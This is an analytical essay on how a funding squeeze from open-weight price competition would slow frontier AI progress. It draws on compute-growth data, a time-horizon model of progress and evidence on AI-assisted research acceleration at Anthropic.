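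The remaining price pressure would depend on what the surviving developers released, and Alibaba and Meta already hold back their best models. If the independent developers disappeared and the rest released only older models, open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI could raise their prices again.

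## How a loss of funding would change the pace of AI progress

A loss of funding slows the race only if AI progress depends on the computers the money would have bought. Frontier developers have increased their spending so fast that a loss of funding would probably slow the increase rather than reverse it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

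These figures include serving compute, so they don't show how fast research compute has grown. They also understate the growth in computing power, because AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If spending triples in a year, computing power grows about 3.9-fold, which is close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

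*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts that developers will spend less on building AI if capital becomes scarcer, but leaves open whether progress would then continue at a slower, steady rate or stall. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate how much this would delay progress.

### A model of progress with less compute

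The model measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. METR, which tests AI systems, found that the 50 percent horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

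The first equation is

Y = F(AC),

where Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, A doubles. The second equation makes A depend on E, the computing power used for experiments. After a while it gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

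growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a doubling counts as 0.69 and a quadrupling as 1.39.)

The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, doubling all research compute eventually makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long. Larger training runs alone would make it 1.37 times as long, and the rest of the increase would come from better algorithms found through more experiments.

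The model assumes that computing power, not researchers' time, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more computers. The model also assumes that γ stays constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. Horizons rose fairly steadily with compute over a roughly 10,000-fold range, but less steeply at the top. They don't consider the evidence decisive because they tested only two families.

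They then used OpenAI's projections from September 2025, in which its computing power grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The table shows how much later AI would reach each milestone than if the historical rate had continued.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |
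| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because AI would reach them after the slowdown had begun. A funding shortage that began today would likewise delay distant goals more than near ones.

Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

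### What a squeeze would cost in months

Suppose a developer's spending on research compute had been tripling every year and now only doubles. Chips improve by 30 percent a year, so the developer's computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold. In the model, the time horizon of the developer's AI would then double every 9.8 months instead of every 6.9. The faster rate almost exactly matches what METR measured up to 2025, so the parameters fit the past well.

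This would be a very large funding shortfall. A developer that spent $50 billion in the first year would have spent $150 billion in the second and $450 billion in the third. With the slowdown, it would spend $100 billion and $200 billion, or $300 billion less over those two years. Anthropic's $600 million revenue loss from lower prices is far smaller. Even a 30 percent price cut, which would have cost Anthropic about $5.1 billion in a quarter, couldn't cause a slowdown on this scale unless investors and lenders also provided less money.

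OpenAI already plans for its compute spending to grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI then spends the $856 billion in its July presentation by 2030, its spending will grow by an average of about 65 percent a year. The delay from a loss of funding should therefore be measured against this plan rather than against spending that triples every year, which was never likely to last.

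Prices 10 percent below plan would leave OpenAI $76 billion short over the five years, about 9 percent of its planned spending. If investors replaced none of this and OpenAI cut all its computing by 9 percent, the model implies a delay of about a month and a half. If research used half of the computing and took the whole cut, the delay would be about three months. Prices 30 percent below plan would cause a delay of five months to a year. These figures assume that lower prices don't lead customers to buy more.

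The delays are short because the cut reduces the amount of compute each year but not its growth rate. A developer with 9 percent fewer computers reaches any given number of computers a little later. The delay is longer for more distant milestones only if the cut also lowers the growth rate, for example because investors lose confidence and offer less each year.

Cutting experiments but not training runs would slow AI progress less at first. If experimental compute grew half as fast and training compute kept growing as before, the model implies that growth in the time horizon would eventually fall by about a quarter.

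### How newer measurements change the estimate

AI progress has sped up since the period the model covers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, time horizons would reach one month (about 167 working hours) around September 2027, years before either date in the 2025 forecast.

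Within the model, more spending alone can't explain this. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require computing power to grow almost 14-fold a year, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's spending has grown nearly that fast. Something else must have contributed, such as better training methods or AI that helps with research. More compute wasn't the only cause of an earlier acceleration either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, which is roughly when developers began training reasoning models.

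The effect of a funding squeeze now depends on whether this extra progress needs compute. The table again compares tripling research spending each year with doubling it. Both cases start from a horizon of 27 hours, and a one-year task is 2,000 working hours.

| | Doubling time before the squeeze | Doubling time after it | Delay to one-month tasks | Delay to one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with its 2025 parameters | 6.9 months | 9.8 months | 8 months | 18 months |
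| New pace, all progress depends on compute | 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| New pace, the extra progress doesn't depend on compute | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 2 months | 4 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay in every case because each milestone is closer. Compute remains as important in the second row, where progress still slows by 30 percent. The newer tasks differ from the older ones, so combining the two sets of measurements is rough. None of these milestones is transformative AI, which may need abilities that software tasks don't measure.

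### When chips and power are the limit

A developer short of money may lose little computing power if there were no more chips for it to buy. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose the world has 100 computers for rent and developers together have $130 to spend on them. The price settles at $1.30 per computer. If a loss of funding cuts the developers' budgets by 10 percent, to $117, the price falls to $1.17 and they still rent all 100. The owners of the computers earn less, but research continues at the same pace.

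New supply takes years to build. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how long a developer must wait for computers, depending on how much it invests.

| Investment | What limits it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
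| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Memory is a growing part of the problem. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, rose from 52 percent of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Power is another limit. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and the company expected to need more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

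AI companies have raised money fairly easily. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, much of which lenders had arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to limit compute growth.

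But the supply of chips also depends on money. A chipmaker builds a factory because it expects orders, so weak funding in 2026 could mean fewer chips in 2029 or 2030. The world's new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their own capacity faster than that by taking a larger share of the total.

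Anthropic and OpenAI can keep adding computing power faster than the world as a whole for a few more years. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest was used for tasks such as choosing which posts and ads people see, or running open-weight models. If Anthropic and OpenAI began with 20 percent and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five.

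A shortage therefore doesn't protect frontier research as well as the example with 100 computers suggests. Frontier developers have to outbid other users to increase their share. If open-weight competition takes away some of their money, companies that serve open-weight models could rent the computers instead. The world would then use just as many chips but do less frontier research with them.

After that, frontier developers could increase their compute only as fast as the world's supply grew. Growing fourfold a year would then require total AI capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Compute growth is therefore likely to slow around the end of the decade even without a loss of funding. A developer that lost funding before then would miss part of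 its fastest growth.

### When another developer takes the computers

When one developer gives up computing capacity, others can still use it. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a tenant can't pay, the cloud company can look for another tenant or use the machines itself.

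SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is an example of this. Epoch AI estimates that the data center has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit for comparing different chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly a million H100s or somewhat more at the end of 2025, so the deal increased its computing power by up to 30 percent. In the time horizon model, that equals less than two months of Anthropic's usual growth, if it used the same share of the new computers for research as of the old ones.

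Such transfers could even speed up progress at the frontier, because a weak developer's computers may contribute nothing to the world's best model until a stronger developer rents them. The new renter may also pay less than the previous one did. If compute prices fall by 20 percent, a developer whose budget has also fallen by 20 percent can rent as much as before.

Cheap computing capacity helps less if every frontier developer loses funding at the same time. Google or Meta might take some of the spare capacity, but they might use it for ads. Low prices would also hurt the cloud companies, which would then order fewer chips. A developer can benefit from the low prices for a year or two, but the industry would stop building new computers during that time.

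### When algorithms and AI researchers replace compute

Better algorithms let developers do more with the computers they have. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, almost as large a gain as tripling spending brings. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

A developer with less money can't count on algorithmic progress to continue, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. In the model, slower growth in experimental compute eventually slows algorithmic progress almost in proportion. Other researchers' papers can help for a while, but they also depend on somebody paying for experiments.

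AI systems that help with research could loosen this link. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study, with access to internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

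The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Training compute is only part of research compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, the author of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

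speed of progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labor includes work by both people and AI. If labor doubles and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 percent. To double the speed of progress without more compute, labor would have to grow about 3.5-fold. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to speed up researchers by the same factor to double overall progress.

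The equation also gives the extra labor needed to make up for lost compute. A developer with 10 percent less research compute needs about 9 percent more labor to keep the same pace, which AI assistance could probably supply within months. A developer with half the compute needs 76 percent more labor, and without it, progress slows by 27 percent.

Tom Davidson thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strongest form of the compute bottleneck, because extra labor wouldn't have helped much if compute had strictly limited progress (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may show their advantages only in very large training runs. A developer that couldn't afford such runs might never discover those algorithms.

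AI labor also needs computers. Epoch AI found that the value of coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. When people did all the research, a developer that lost half its research compute still had all its researchers. If AI agents did all the research, the same loss would halve both the compute for experiments and the compute for running the agents. Greenblatt's equation then gives a 50 percent slowdown instead of 27 percent. AI assistance could therefore make research less dependent on compute at first and more dependent on it once people do little of the work.

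Timing could matter more than either effect. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Existing contracts will probably keep Anthropic's compute growing through 2027, so a loss of income now would come too late to affect a takeoff that fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

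Better data on how developers divide their computing power would help settle this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures and gives a snapshot of the company's own. If other developers did the same, researchers could check whether those with less computing power for research progress more slowly.

### One company, the leading edge and the number of contenders

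When one developer loses funding, overall AI progress can slow by much less than that developer does. Suppose developer A would reach a milestone two months before developer B, but A loses funding and needs five more months. B then reaches it first, only two months later than A would have.

Because the leading developers were so close in late 2026, a funding squeeze on one of them would delay the leading edge by a few weeks at most, unless the others depended on its work. They may to some extent, since Epoch AI notes that developers with less compute can keep up partly by copying stronger ones. Slowing a developer that others have been learning from would slow them too.

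A company with less money doesn't necessarily fall behind. Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At OpenAI's rate of growth, that gap equals about eight months. Yet by 2026 Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and models at least as good. Evidently, research skill and how a company uses its computers can outweigh a twofold difference in spending.

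A loss of funding would slow progress at the frontier substantially only if it affected every developer near the frontier. Price pressure from open-weight models affects all of them, but unequally. Google can keep funding research from its advertising profits, so the delay at the frontier could never be much longer than Google's own delay plus the time it needs to catch up with the leader.

If the leaders slowed down together, open-weight developers would catch up for a while. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A smaller gap would lower closed models' prices further and could worsen the funding shortage. Open-weight developers would then slow down too, because they would have less new work to copy.

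Reducing the number of developers has a less predictable effect. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of making some breakthrough in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. If two drop out, it falls to 49 percent. But the remaining three could hire the other two's researchers and rent their computers. If this raised each one's chance to 31 percent, the total would return to 67 percent. A larger increase would make the breakthrough more likely than it was with five developers.
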